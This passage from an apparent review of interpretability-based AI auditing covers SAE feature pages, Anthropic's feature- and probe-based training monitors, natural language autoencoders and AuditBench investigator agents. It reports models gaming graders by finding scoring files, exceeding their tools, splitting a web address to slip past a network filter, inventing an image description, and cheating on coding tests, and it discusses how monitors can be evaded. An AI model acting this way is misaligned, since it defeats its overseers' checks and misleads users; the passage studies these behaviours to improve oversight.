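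Training for precision can go too far. When He and colleagues had their training process select from ten candidate labels per feature instead of two, the labels were better at producing activating text but worse at describing how the feature affects the model's output. The researchers suggest that rewarding strong activation narrows a label's meaning.

Extra detail can also mislead a reader, as the survey in *Semantic Regexes* shows. The survey compared plain-English feature labels with labels in a structured format, which specify an exact string, a word in all its forms or a category of words, optionally within a given context. The researchers recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 GPT-2 features that both kinds of label described accurately. Each expert saw three labels of each kind, all for different features. For each label, the expert wrote three phrases that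 should activate the feature and one near miss that should not.

The researchers scored each answer by how sharply the expert had located the feature's boundary:

$$\text{score} = \max_{j=1,2,3} a(\text{phrase}_j) - a(\text{near miss})$$

where $a$ is the feature's highest activation on a phrase. A score near zero or below means that the expert could not separate text that activates the feature from text that does not.

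One feature responds to variants of "expected to". Its plain label included a note that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, so one expert offered, as a near miss, a sentence that only mentioned "expected to" without predicting anything, but it activated the feature strongly. The structured label made the boundary clearer by specifying any form of "expect" followed by "to". For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", one expert took the plain label to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.".

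Short labels caused problems too. The structured label for one feature specified only days of the week, and many experts answered with single words such as "Monday". These activated the feature only slightly, because it responds more strongly to a day within a full sentence. The plain label mentioned days "indicating specific events" and led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

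Structured labels did as well or better on nine of the 12 features. The survey shows that experts can misread an accurate label. It does not show how often either format would mislead an auditor, because it had only about six people per label and used features picked for their accurate labels.

A label also depends on which texts the labelling model receives. The researchers labelled the same features five times, each time from a different random sample of activating text. The structured method gave identical labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two plain-language methods. Many of the labels may differ only in wording, but these differences make it harder to search the labels or notice that two features have the same function.

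### What the strongest examples hide

An auditor can check a label against the feature's top texts, the ones that activate it most strongly, but these may not show what activates it more weakly, as happened with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In SAEfarer, one feature's top texts were about nuclear weapons, but at lower strengths it responded to troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, threats from abroad and other aspects of international conflict. Another feature's top texts were about the Space Shuttle, while its weaker activations included people being "shuttled" from place to place, an aircraft carrier called *Enterprise* and fans of *Star Trek*. Kerrigan and colleagues describe this pattern as common.

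SAEfarer counts an article as activating a feature if the feature has any positive value on it. A feature could therefore rank high for errors because of many weak activations, while the texts at the top of its page show a use unrelated to those errors. An auditor would then be looking for the cause of the errors in the wrong texts.

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can also use a word in more than one sense. A user of ConceptViz examined a feature whose label referred to plants and related topics. Most of the texts matched the label, but in one strongly activating passage "plant" meant a factory. The feature appeared to respond mainly to the word, although increasing its activation while the model wrote about a garden did produce more botanical vocabulary. The user noticed the exception because ConceptViz plots each text by how strongly it activates the feature and how closely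 it matches the label, so texts that score high on only one stand apart.

DECODE draws example texts equally from four bands of activation strength. This gives a fairer picture of the feature, but readers have to make sense of more varied text.

Short excerpts can also leave out text that affects a feature, because its activation at one word can depend on words much earlier in the document. In SAEfarer, copying an excerpt into the test box did not always reproduce the activation. The students found features with high error rates where the model's confusion looked reasonable, but without the full article they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the dataset listed the wrong topic. Several asked to see whole articles, which would take longer to read.

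### Features that miss matching text

Example texts show where a feature was active and leave out similar texts where it was not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten new ones in the same vein. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature:

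$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\text{new texts that activate feature } i}{\text{all new texts written for feature } i}$$

In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average feature sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Features in the larger dictionaries, which auditors need for rarer concepts, are therefore somewhat less dependable on average.

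Some features that looked easy to interpret had much lower sensitivity. In one million-feature dictionary, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. An auditor reading the page for one of these 82 features would see a clear pattern and could assume that the feature responds whenever the pattern occurs.

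Tian and colleagues tested whether generated texts that failed to activate a feature did so because they didn't match its examples. They had people compare texts with the feature's examples without knowing where the texts came from. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated.

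One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active instead, much as the "sta" feature was inactive on "state". An auditor therefore cannot conclude from an inactive feature that the concept is absent. For example, a feature for harmful requests might be inactive throughout a transcript that contains a harmful request.

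The averages cover only fairly common features. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 activating texts for each feature from a sample of two million tokens, and they dropped features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries, so nobody knows whether features for rare events, such as a secret trigger, are more or less sensitive than common ones.

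The study also offers some evidence that labels lose information. In early tests, adding a machine-written label to the example texts made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers thought the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

### How well experts judge features

The three experts who used DECODE had to judge whether a feature had an accurate label, a label that missed a pattern in the wording, a label that missed the context, an arbitrary split from a similar feature, or no coherent pattern at all. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' answers with one author's slower review of the same 233 features. That review is also one person's opinion and drew on a language model's reasoning, so disagreeing with it is not always an error.

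They measured agreement with the F1 score. For each category, precision $P$ is the share of the features an expert placed there that the author also placed there, and recall $R$ is the share of the author's features that the expert found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each score is an average over the five categories, so rare categories counted as much as common ones. The experts scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63 on the features they judged themselves. When a classifier extended their judgements to features they had not read, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.29. Many of the features were ambiguous by design, so scores on typical features might be higher.

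Over all 233 features, each expert's combined results scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 scored by fixed rules that used no human judgement. But the errors differed. The experts and their classifiers identified 67% to 87% of the features with no coherent pattern, while the rules identified only 10% of them and marked 58% as having sound labels. The experts and their classifiers recognised fewer of the sound labels, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the rules. Human readers were useful here mainly because they rejected labels that automatic scores had made look acceptable.

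Pooling the three experts' judgements raised the score to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifiers' guesses with another expert's direct judgement, and only a little from majority votes on features that several people had read. A company with three auditors might therefore do better to have them read different features and get second opinions only on doubtful ones.

The order in which people read a page may also matter. One expert read a summary of the machine-written labels before the example texts. For a feature summarised as "missing", the expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The expert reversed two other judgements in the same way. The other two experts formed their own idea from the texts first and did not show this anchoring, in which an initial suggestion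 skews later judgement. Three people are too few to establish the cause, but it would be easy to hide the label until the reader has looked at the texts.

One of the experts also said that patterns in wording were easier to overlook than patterns in meaning. That would be a serious weakness when searching for a trigger phrase, because the activating texts may have only the exact words in common.

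### What experiments on other explanations found

Researchers studied how people use explanations of AI models long before SAEs became common. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants made predictions with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

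Even experienced professionals can misjudge interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists and found that they often trusted the tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) came closer to an audit in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on misleading signals they had planted in the data. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. An auditor of a new model usually does not know which signal to look for either.

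*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

They argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. Let $R$ be the expected score of an ideal decision-maker with given information, $X$ the facts of a case, $\hat Y$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from those two. Then

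$$R_{X \cup \hat Y \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat Y}$$

because an ideal reasoner could already extract anything useful in $Z$ from the facts and the prediction. An explanation of this kind can help only because real people fail to use all the information they have. Its practical value is therefore the difference it makes to people's decisions, which researchers can measure only by comparing people who have the explanation with people who do not.

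None of the five studies of feature tools made that comparison for an audit or asked participants to find a planted flaw. The game with the hidden objective involved a planted flaw, but it had too few teams for a fair comparison. A better test would randomly assign auditors to work with or without feature pages, give them both sound and flawed models, and compare how often each group reached the right verdict.

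## Filtering, grouping and summarising before a person reads

People need a minute or more to read a feature's page and often misjudge it, so a developer cannot rely on people alone to monitor a model throughout its training. The usual solution is triage, in which software sorts the material and people see only part of it. Anthropic describes how it does this in its system cards, the long safety reports it publishes with each major model.

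### How Anthropic monitors features during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a pipeline that monitored the model during post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. It used an SAE trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and worked as follows:

1. Researchers listed concepts that worried them, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and evaluation awareness (recognising a test).
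2. Software built sets of contrasting examples for each concept, and the researchers used these to find the matching SAE features.
3. From time to time they sampled transcripts from post-training and calculated the highest value each chosen feature reached in each transcript.
4. The pipeline flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection that shows what values are normal.
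5. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a deceitful character.
6. After a further filter for notable or concerning behaviour, people read the worst clusters.

The pipeline uses features only to select transcripts, which people then read. Anthropic does not say how many transcripts were flagged or read, so outsiders cannot work out how much reading the pipeline saved or how often its flags were justified.

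Taking a feature's highest value across a transcript works well for brief events, because activity at a single token can flag the whole transcript. Averaging over each turn, as Der and colleagues proposed, would dilute such an event. But a longer transcript has more chances to cross the threshold by accident. If an ordinary token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it, a transcript of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 50,000 tokens would have a 39% chance.

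False alarms also increase with the number of features. A 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so 50 unrelated features, each with its own threshold, would together flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts. The figure would be lower for related features, which tend to be active together, but the filters in steps 5 and 6 would still have a lot to remove.

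### What the monitoring found

Anthropic describes three of the many flagged episodes. In one, Mythos Preview searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored and eventually found files containing the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

In another case, the model had to complete a task in a web browser and decided that its tools were inadequate. It used the computer's application finder to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active at the time.

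The third episode is harder to judge. The task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this. The solution was valid, and a person reading only the transcript might have overlooked the episode. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for an action it internally represented as wrong could make it more willing to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

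Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the pipeline had exposed, but never used feature activations as a training signal. Punishing a model whenever its deception feature was active could teach it to deceive without activating the feature, which would make the monitor useless.

### Concepts that nobody listed

A monitor of this kind can flag only the concepts on its list. If nobody thought to include sabotage, a sabotage feature could be active in every transcript and the monitor would flag none of them. Anthropic partly compensated by adding features that researchers had noticed while analysing individual transcripts, but the researchers first had to find those transcripts by other methods.

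A complete list of reward-hacking features would be difficult to write, as the Llama version of the model with the hidden objective shows. The feature that tracked this model's biases looks like a chemistry and technology feature in the original Llama model, so anyone choosing features by their labels would probably have left it out. A listed feature can also miss the text it was chosen to detect, since some features are inactive on text that matches their apparent meaning.

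In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described a trial of the reverse approach. Researchers began with transcripts that other checks had flagged as concerning. They gave a Claude-based investigator tools for searching all the features active in each transcript, and told it to look for conflicts between those features and the model's stated reasoning.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that was not there, and the model made up a description. Its written reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active at the time. In another case, a "not legitimate" feature was active when the model gave up a correct claim because the user objected.

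Few people would put "missing attachment" on a list of dangerous concepts, so the ordinary pipeline would not have monitored it. But the investigator saw only transcripts that already looked bad, so the approach is better suited to explaining known incidents than to finding new ones.

### How many false alarms a filter produces

Suppose a filter has to sort $N$ features, of which $K$ matter. If it has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the irrelevant features (its false-positive rate), the share of flagged features that matter is

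$$\text{precision} = \frac{rK}{rK + f(N-K)}$$

If ten of a model's million features are relevant, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine of them along with about 10,000 irrelevant ones. A person would need 167 hours to read all the flagged features at a minute each, and only one in 1,100 would be relevant.

With a false-positive rate of 0.01% and the same recall, the filter would flag about 109 features, nine of them relevant, and reading them would take less than two hours. For half of the flagged features to be relevant, the filter could wrongly flag only nine of the 999,990 irrelevant ones.

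An auditor usually cannot cut 10,000 flagged features to 109 just by tightening the threshold, because a tighter threshold also excludes relevant features. The table shows the size of this effect, assuming that the scores of irrelevant features follow a bell curve and those of relevant features follow the same curve shifted up by 3.6 standard deviations. That shift gives 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

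| False-positive rate | Features flagged | Relevant features found, of 10 | Precision | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,009 | 9.9 | 0.01% | 1,667 hours |
| 1% | 10,009 | 9.0 | 0.09% | 167 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,007 | 7.0 | 0.7% | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 105 | 4.6 | 4% | 1.7 hours |
| 0.001% | 13 | 2.6 | 20% | 13 minutes |

Tightening the threshold until only 0.01% of irrelevant features pass would cut the reading time by 99%, but the filter would miss more than half of the relevant ones. To keep all nine, the auditor would need a better score. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so an auditor would have to measure these rates on examples with known answers.

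The right threshold depends on what the auditor needs. In the game with the hidden objective, one good lead was enough. If ten features were relevant, a filter with 46% recall would flag at least one of them 99.8% of the time, assuming its misses were independent. If only one feature were relevant, the filter would miss it 54% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to transcripts. If one transcript in 200 shows some bad habit, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 31%, which is workable. For an event that occurs in one transcript in 100,000, the same filter's precision falls to 0.09%, and so many false alarms can also weaken a reader's concentration. Threshold filters are therefore much better at finding common habits than rare incidents, although a rare incident may matter most.

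### What grouping saves and what it loses

Grouping lets a person dismiss many similar items after reading a few. If software sorted 10,000 flagged transcripts into 100 clusters and a person read three from each, they would read 300 transcripts. At a minute each, that would take five hours, though most transcripts take longer.

Clustering works well when the relevant transcripts are in a cluster of their own. If a relevant transcript is in a cluster with 99 harmless ones, a person who reads three at random has only a 3% chance of seeing it. In Anthropic's pipeline, they may have no chance, because software removes some clusters before anyone looks. For example, a transcript in which the model deceived its user while helping with a novel could be grouped with harmless stories and removed with them.

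Losses also accumulate from one stage to the next. If the threshold, the removal of dull clusters and the filter for concerning behaviour each kept 90% of the relevant transcripts that reached them, about 73% would reach a person. Because one Claude model groups another Claude model's transcripts, it may also miss some of the problems that the other model would miss.

### Activation oracles

Even when a feature is well chosen, the reader still has to work out what it means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, criticises SAEs and similar tools for this. Two newer methods produce sentences instead.

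An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model under study on text whose contents they know, such as a conversation with a particular system prompt (standing instructions from a developer). They record the activations and train the oracle to use them to answer questions about the text. Karvonen and colleagues named the method in 2025 and found that the oracle's answers improved if it first learned to reconstruct the surrounding text.

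Activation oracles appeal to auditors, who could ask one whether the model suspects it is being tested or is hiding an instruction. *AuditBench* includes these oracles among the tools it tests with AI auditors.

The method's weakness is that it needs correct answers to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that researchers can train an oracle only on information they have some way of knowing, such as the contents of a system prompt. They do not know a model's hidden motives, so an auditor who asks about motives is relying on the oracle to generalise from easier questions.

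### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to avoid needing known answers. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a short list of features.

It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation $h$ takes the place of one token, and writes a description $z$. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

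$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description gets more reward the more closely the reconstructor can reproduce the activation from it.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with ordinary training on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the NLA typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80% for the NLAs in the paper. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting point helps keep the descriptions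 readable.

In an audit, NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that people can check in other ways. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker on slight and misleading evidence. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

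The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

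In a test closer to an audit, AI agents used NLAs to investigate the model with the hidden objective. These agents found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. Semantic search, the simple method that rivalled SAEs in the original game, requires that data.

### Invented details

Training rewards an NLA when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its description, so a description can be rewarded even if some of it is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of text about a historical dynasty, for which an NLA might name a king the text never mentions. If the king belongs to that dynasty, the reconstructor will probably still produce nearly the same activation.

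The description of the rabbit couplet refers to a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and quotes a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. A reader can quickly spot these errors by checking the prompt, but has no text to check when a description concerns something the model never wrote down, such as a suspicion that it was being tested.

The researchers found that the general theme of a description was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. As an indirect check, they also compared descriptions across types of transcript. NLA descriptions indicated evaluation awareness more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. This supports using NLAs to compare groups of transcripts, but doesn't show that any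 single description is correct.

SAE features have a different weakness. A reader can check the texts on a feature's page, but the feature may show only what an action involved, not how the model regarded it. In one Mythos Preview episode, a safety filter blocked a script because it included a dangerous permission. The model agreed with the block, then wrote a version that left a place for the user to add the permission later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote, which looks like evidence of wrongdoing.

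Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer on this model, and its descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate and thought it right to leave the decision to the user. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. This reading is more charitable than the features alone suggest, and it depends on a tool that can invent details. When the features and the verbalizer disagree, an auditor needs a third source of evidence.

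### How the monitoring changed during 2026

Anthropic's monitoring came to depend less on SAE features over a few months. The table compares the pipelines for three models.

| Model | Card published | What flagged a transcript | Coverage of post-training | Tools for a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | SAE features | Periodic samples | SAE features and an activation verbalizer |
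| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | SAE features | Periodic samples | Investigator with SAE tools; a separate NLA survey |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Trained probes | Every transcript for most of the process | Investigator that mainly used an NLA |

In the NLA survey of Opus 4.8, researchers looked for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. They sampled tens of thousands of episodes, took activations at 50 random tokens from each, and had the NLA describe them. The descriptions were sentences, which are easier to understand than features, but there were at least half a million of them. A person would have needed about 1,400 hours to read them at ten seconds each, so the researchers used a Claude-based classifier instead.

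The classifier flagged about 5% of episodes as showing awareness of a grader that the prompt had not suggested and the model had not mentioned. It flagged 0.5% of episodes as showing the model adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader, though many of these cases may have been harmless. Anthropic was not fully confident in its classifiers, and thought 5% could be too low because the survey covered so few tokens. If a thought occupied 1% of an episode's tokens, 50 randomly sampled tokens would miss it 61% of the time.

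The survey also reintroduced the problem of preset concepts. An NLA can describe anything in an activation, but the classifier checked only for graders, so no one would have read a description of an unexpected danger.

For Claude Mythos 5, the researchers switched to trained probes for flagging transcripts. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations, so it doesn't need a dictionary with a suitable feature. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, lists dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness among the areas the probes covered. Because the probes ran on every transcript for most of post-training, they could catch incidents that periodic sampling would have missed. But the researchers still had to choose the concepts in advance.

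A Claude model again grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most concerning ones. The investigator then examined these, along with transcripts from other sources. In one transcript, from a separate set of automated tests, Mythos 5 had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 presented the next step as a check on whether the network was reachable, but its command split the web address into pieces that the filter would not recognise. The NLA described this as a trick to get past the filter.

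In that case the command confirmed the description. The investigator also reported that the model sometimes stopped work because of fatigue or worry about running out of tokens, without giving those reasons. Such claims are much harder to confirm. Anthropic warned that an NLA's description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

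In November, Anthropic reported a related measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2 that summarised a set of test transcripts as one percentage. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. According to cheema's blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

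The blogger objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers of the card therefore cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results on other tests. Summarising the transcripts as a single percentage saves a lot of reading but leaves out what the model did in each one.

Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities towards this kind of work. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, the team has historically focused mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components, which is what it built its SAEs to do. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, including monitoring a model's activations and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

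One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The new priorities make a complete catalogue of features less central, but they make it more important for auditors to find the right activations to examine.

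## Handing the search to AI agents

In Anthropic's monitoring, a Claude-based investigator already does part of the search through features on its own. An agent can open far more feature pages than a person can, and a company can run many copies at once. Researchers have tested these agents on models with planted flaws and, more recently, on behaviour that nobody planted. Features have sometimes helped an agent find a flaw it would otherwise have missed, but in the largest comparison they made little difference overall.

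### How an investigator agent works

An investigator agent is a language model that works in a loop to find out what is wrong with a target model. Its instructions state this task and list the tools it can use. The agent writes out what it will try and calls a tool. Software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the agent decides what to do next. The loop ends when the agent files a report or uses up its allowance.

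In July 2025, Anthropic described an early agent of this kind that could chat with the target model, search training data and use interpretability tools. *Automated AI Alignment Auditing* (Kumar, 2026) lists five tools for working with features, which let the agent list the features most active on a prompt, open the details of one, follow it from token to token, steer with it, and look up features with similar directions. Human auditors using SAEs took much the same steps in the hidden-objective game. In one run, the agent suspected from the features that its target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a test.

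The agent in *AuditBench* is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It keeps a research log and a running list of suspected behaviours. Software prompts it to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, and then to narrow its findings to ten predictions. Another language model compares these with a description of the planted behaviour. The run counts as a success if any prediction is right.

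### Agents in the game with the hidden objective

Anthropic had its agent repeatedly play the auditing game that four human teams had each played once. Under what the company called realistic conditions, the agent uncovered the hidden objective in 13% of runs.

The agent tended to settle on an early hypothesis and keep pursuing it. Anthropic responded by running many agents in parallel and having an outer agent pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on the work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a run took three to eight hours and the outer agent started from ten reports.

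Pooling helped, but some correct answers probably got lost on the way. If each of ten independent runs has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

An outer agent that always recognised a correct report would have won about 75% of the time. With about four runs to choose from, it would have won 42% of the time. This comparison is rough because the pooled runs may have differed from the single ones.

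Anthropic described interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data as "key" to winning. Boyer noted that the agent seemed to need one or the other. If so, removing the feature tools would hurt the agent most when it also couldn't search the data. This fits the human game, where a semantic search with the right query found the planted documents as readily as the SAE did. An auditor with a model's weights but not its training data would have to rely on features or on a newer tool, such as the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents used to win without the data.

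Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so they are an imperfect guide to the tools human auditors need. The agents were less successful on a real model. Software company Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* reports that the investigator agent found ways to make Claude Opus 4 produce harmful content but missed subtler problems that Anthropic had documented, such as blackmail.

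### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single game cannot show whether a tool works on other flaws. *AuditBench* planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. One method used only answers with the confession edited out, while the other also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Every combination of behaviour and methods was used, which gave 56 models.

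The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. All 13 sets let it chat with the model, and 12 added one other tool. The difference between a set's success rate and the rate with chat alone measures what the extra tool contributed.

### What the SAE tool gave the agent

The agent in this comparison could not browse the dictionary or choose which text to run. It could call a tool that took no input and always returned the same kind of list, produced as follows:

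1. Software ran the target model on 50 fixed prompts of the sort an auditor might ask any model, and recorded the activations at layer 50.
2. Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B converted the activations into features, and the tool kept the 50 most active features at each token.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded features that concerned syntax or other low-level properties of the text.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4.
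5. The agent received the features that were left, along with their labels.

Most of the reduction happened before the agent read anything. If the prompts averaged 20 tokens, step 2 alone would leave 50,000 activations. The researchers say the raw output of tools like this is too long and noisy for agents to use directly. An agent can read much faster than a person, but it still needs a ranking rule and a filter.

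The coherence filter could also discard useful evidence. If one revealing feature were active at a token where the other active features had nothing in common, the tool would probably drop that token and the feature with it. The researchers chose the threshold by trying 11 values on 12 of the models. Lower thresholds let through too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

The tool relies on labels written for the original Llama model, which can be wrong for a retrained copy, as with the supposed chemistry feature in the Llama version of the hidden-objective model. An agent that saw only the wrong label would have little reason to investigate further.

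### How much the tools helped

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write a large, varied batch of prompts, ran them on the target and returned the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three needs access to the target's internals.

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in ordinary language, did better and beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. A tool that steered the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

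The usefulness of tools that examine a model's internals depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average effect of the five such tools, including SAEs.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Change in success rate compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Edited answers only | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Edited answers only | about 1 point or less |
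| Documents describing it | Edited answers and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Edited answers and confessions | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. Those models were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, as was the model in Anthropic's original game. This may be one reason features looked more useful in that game. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools added to chat did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

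### A success and a failure with the same tool

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool's list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

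This shows that a list of features can point an agent to a subject it would not have thought of. But the researchers picked the case as an illustration, and the model was one of the 12 they had used to tune the tools. Other tools also worked better on this model. Activation oracles led to the answer in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the prompting tools did so in 15.

The SAE tool also produced relevant features for a model that cheats on impossible programming problems. The model writes code that returns the expected results for the known test cases, then presents it as a complete solution. One feature had the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the planted behaviour. The agents that saw it asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check whether the model was writing code just to pass the tests.

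A human reader could easily have made the same mistake, since a model that writes code would be expected to represent programming problems. The label gave the subject of the behaviour but not what was wrong with it. An agent still had to suspect that the model was cheating, then give it a problem it could not solve without cheating.

### Why good evidence did not help

The researchers also tested each tool's output without an agent. In one test, they told a language model what the planted behaviour was and asked whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and offers three explanations.

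Agents underuse good tools. The *AuditBench* blog post reports that they often call a tool five to ten times and then return to ordinary conversation. Agents never called one of the simpler prompting tools in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The best tool did better partly because it wrote and ran a batch of prompts in response to a single request, so the agent did not have to keep calling it.

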